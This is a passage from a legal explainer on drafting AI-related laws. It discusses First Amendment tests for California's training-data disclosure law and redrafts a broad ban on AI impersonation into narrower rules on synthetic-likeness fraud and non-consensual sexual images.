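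Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain how he got there. Strict scrutiny would normally apply to compelled public statements, but Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help customers compare models. He then had to choose between two easier tests:

- ***Zauderer* (1985).** An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under the test from that case, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.
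- ***Central Hudson* (1980).** New York had banned an electric company's promotional advertising, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban. This test requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary.

xAI itself had argued for *Zauderer* as the test for commercial speech, according to the passage of the order that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces. Bernal thought *Central Hudson* fit better, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. He considered it too early to decide whether AB 2013 demands more than necessary, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

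The choice of test could matter for the question about copyright because, under *Central Hudson*, California may have to explain how each disclosure item serves its purpose. California told the appeals court that the summaries help consumers choose a model and called them "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Customers have a clear reason to want to know whether a model learned from personal data. Copyright information seems more useful to artists, though an illustrator still cannot look up a particular drawing (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

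Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit supporting California. Another brief, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems. xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision on November 18, and Popular AI found no ruling as of November 28.

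Based on earlier cases, Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators writing disclosure laws to ask for facts about the product, not judgments that adopt the government's view of a dispute. For example, "list the sources of your training data" is safer than "assess whether your data is biased". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and upheld a city's notice about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. But in 2024 it blocked a rule that made social media companies report on contested subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk.

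### 9. Set penalties in proportion

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and makes it "dependent upon the severity of the violation", so a judge can fine a company less for a late document than for a false one. Minnesota's nudification law also sets a maximum, but applies it to each access, download or use.

The drafter should define what counts as one violation as carefully as the prohibited conduct. Counting victims is usually fairer than counting files, because software can produce a thousand pictures as easily as ten. If other laws punish the same act, the statute should also prevent a double penalty. The European Union reminds its member states of the rule against double punishment in the preamble to its 2026 amendment.

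### 10. Add severability, a review date and a route to guidance

Legislatures often declare that the provisions of a statute "are severable", so that the rest survives if a court strikes down one part. This works only if the parts make sense separately. The example ban is a single sentence, and a court that removed "imitates a real person" would leave a ban on artificial intelligence. If each kind of prohibited conduct has its own paragraph, a court can strike down one paragraph and leave the others in force.

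The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether Article 5 needs changes. A sunset clause is stricter, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. That suits an emergency measure based on thin evidence better than a law protecting crime victims, who could lose that protection because the legislature was too busy to renew it.

People also need a way to learn what the law means before they act. Federal election law lets a person ask the Federal Election Commission about a planned activity, and the agency must normally answer within 60 days. Someone who acts on the answer in good faith does not face penalties for it. This protects people more than an informal promise of lenient enforcement like Colorado's.

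### The example ban, redrafted

The example ban forbids anyone to "develop, offer or use artificial intelligence that imitates a real person". The redraft below applies the ten steps.

> **1. Definition.** A "synthetic likeness" is an image, video or sound, live or recorded, that someone generated or altered with software and that a reasonable person, ignoring any label, would take for a genuine record of an identifiable person. **2. Fraud.** No person may knowingly use a synthetic likeness of another person with intent to defraud. **3. Sexual images.** No person may knowingly (a) share or (b) make a synthetic likeness that shows another person's genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, or shows that person in a sexual act, if the sharer or maker knows that the person depicted has not consented or consciously disregards a substantial risk that the person has not consented. A child cannot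 consent. **4. Exemptions.** Section 3 does not apply to medical care, police work, evidence in legal proceedings, authorized tests of software safeguards, or sharing that is necessary to report on a matter of public concern. **5. Penalty.** A court may impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each person defrauded or depicted, based on the harm, not the number of likenesses. The court must take into account any other penalty for the same conduct. **6. Guidance and review.** The attorney general must answer written questions about planned conduct within 60 days. The state may not penalize anyone who relies on an answer in good faith. The attorney general must report to the legislature on this act after three years. **7. Other law.** If a court invalidates any section or lettered paragraph, the rest remains in force. This act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

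The table explains the main changes.

| Words in the example ban | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "develop, offer" | Removed | A developer cannot know every user's purpose |
| "use" | Use with intent to defraud, or share or make a sexual image | Limits the law to harmful conduct |
| "artificial intelligence" | "software" | Avoids arguments about what counts as AI |
| "imitates" | Would pass for a genuine record | Settles how close the likeness must be and who judges |
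| "a real person" | "another person" | Lets a patient use his own voice |
| "per imitation" | Per victim | Stops penalties from multiplying |

The caller breaks section 2. The person who made sexual images of a colleague breaks section 3, even if he labeled them as fake, because the definition covers images with or without labels. The comedian, the patient and the film studio can continue what they are doing.

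The word "defraud" protects the studio. If section 2 instead forbade people to "deceive someone for gain", the studio could be liable, because some moviegoers who paid for tickets will believe that the actress really speaks Spanish. Fraud has a longer legal history and generally requires a deception that matters to the bargain, so the studio faces much less legal risk.

A state with an impersonation law like California's may not need Section 2 and could pass only the rule on sexual images.

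Section 3 carries more legal risk. A court may well apply strict scrutiny, and the privacy argument that helped persuade courts to uphold laws on real intimate images is weaker for fakes. The ban on making images, in paragraph (b), is more open to challenge than the ban on sharing them, in paragraph (a). In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home, and a defendant could argue that a picture he never shared deserves similar protection. The state would reply that *Stanley* did not involve a real person who had refused consent. If the state lost that argument, a court could strike paragraph (b) and leave paragraph (a) in force.

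### What does the redraft no longer cover?

The example ban would have prohibited all of the following, but the redraft does not:

- A fake recording that someone makes to ruin a reputation. In 2024 police in Baltimore County, Maryland, arrested a school's athletic director over a recording in which the principal seemed to make racist remarks.
- A deceptive video of a candidate before an election.
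- A new song in a living singer's cloned voice, if the seller admits that it is synthetic.
- A chatbot that talks like somebody's dead mother.
- A realistic picture that humiliates a person without showing a sexual act or any of the listed body parts. Leaving out buttocks protects the sumo wrestlers but also permits some cruel pictures of private people.
- General voice-cloning software, even if its developer suspects that some customers are criminals.

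Other laws cover some of these cases. The principal could sue for defamation, and a singer in Tennessee could use the ELVIS Act. A legislature that wants to cover the rest should write a separate rule for each harm and gather evidence for each one. If it put elections back into this law, a successful challenge by satirists could delay protection for the woman in the sexual images.

### Can people evade it?

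Supporters of bright-line rules will object that wrongdoers can claim to be joking or forge a consent form. A claim to be joking is weak if the person also asked for bail money, because courts routinely infer intent from what a person did. The recklessness standard helps with some forged forms, since a man who accepted one from a stranger online and never contacted the woman in the picture may have consciously ignored an obvious risk that it was forged.

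Some wrongdoers will also use foreign websites or downloaded models, a weakness the example ban shares. The ban would simplify the state's case once police had identified a suspect, but it would not help them find one.

A harder problem is that the redraft mostly punishes people after the harm, and Minnesota argued that more than half of victims do not know who made the image. A legislature with good evidence of this could add a section on tools:

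> A person may not offer software or a service to the public if the person designed or markets it for making images that section 3 forbids, or if it readily makes such images because it lacks reasonable safeguards.

The first half comes from the drug paraphernalia ordinance in *Hoffman Estates*, and the second half from the EU's 2026 amendment. Together they would cover a nudification app and an image generator with no filters, but not the software that restores a patient's voice. Companies would probably dispute what "reasonable safeguards" means, so the attorney general's answers under section 6 would matter more here than anywhere else in the act. The legislature should also put this rule in its own section, so that a court can strike it down and leave the rules on fraud and sexual images in force.
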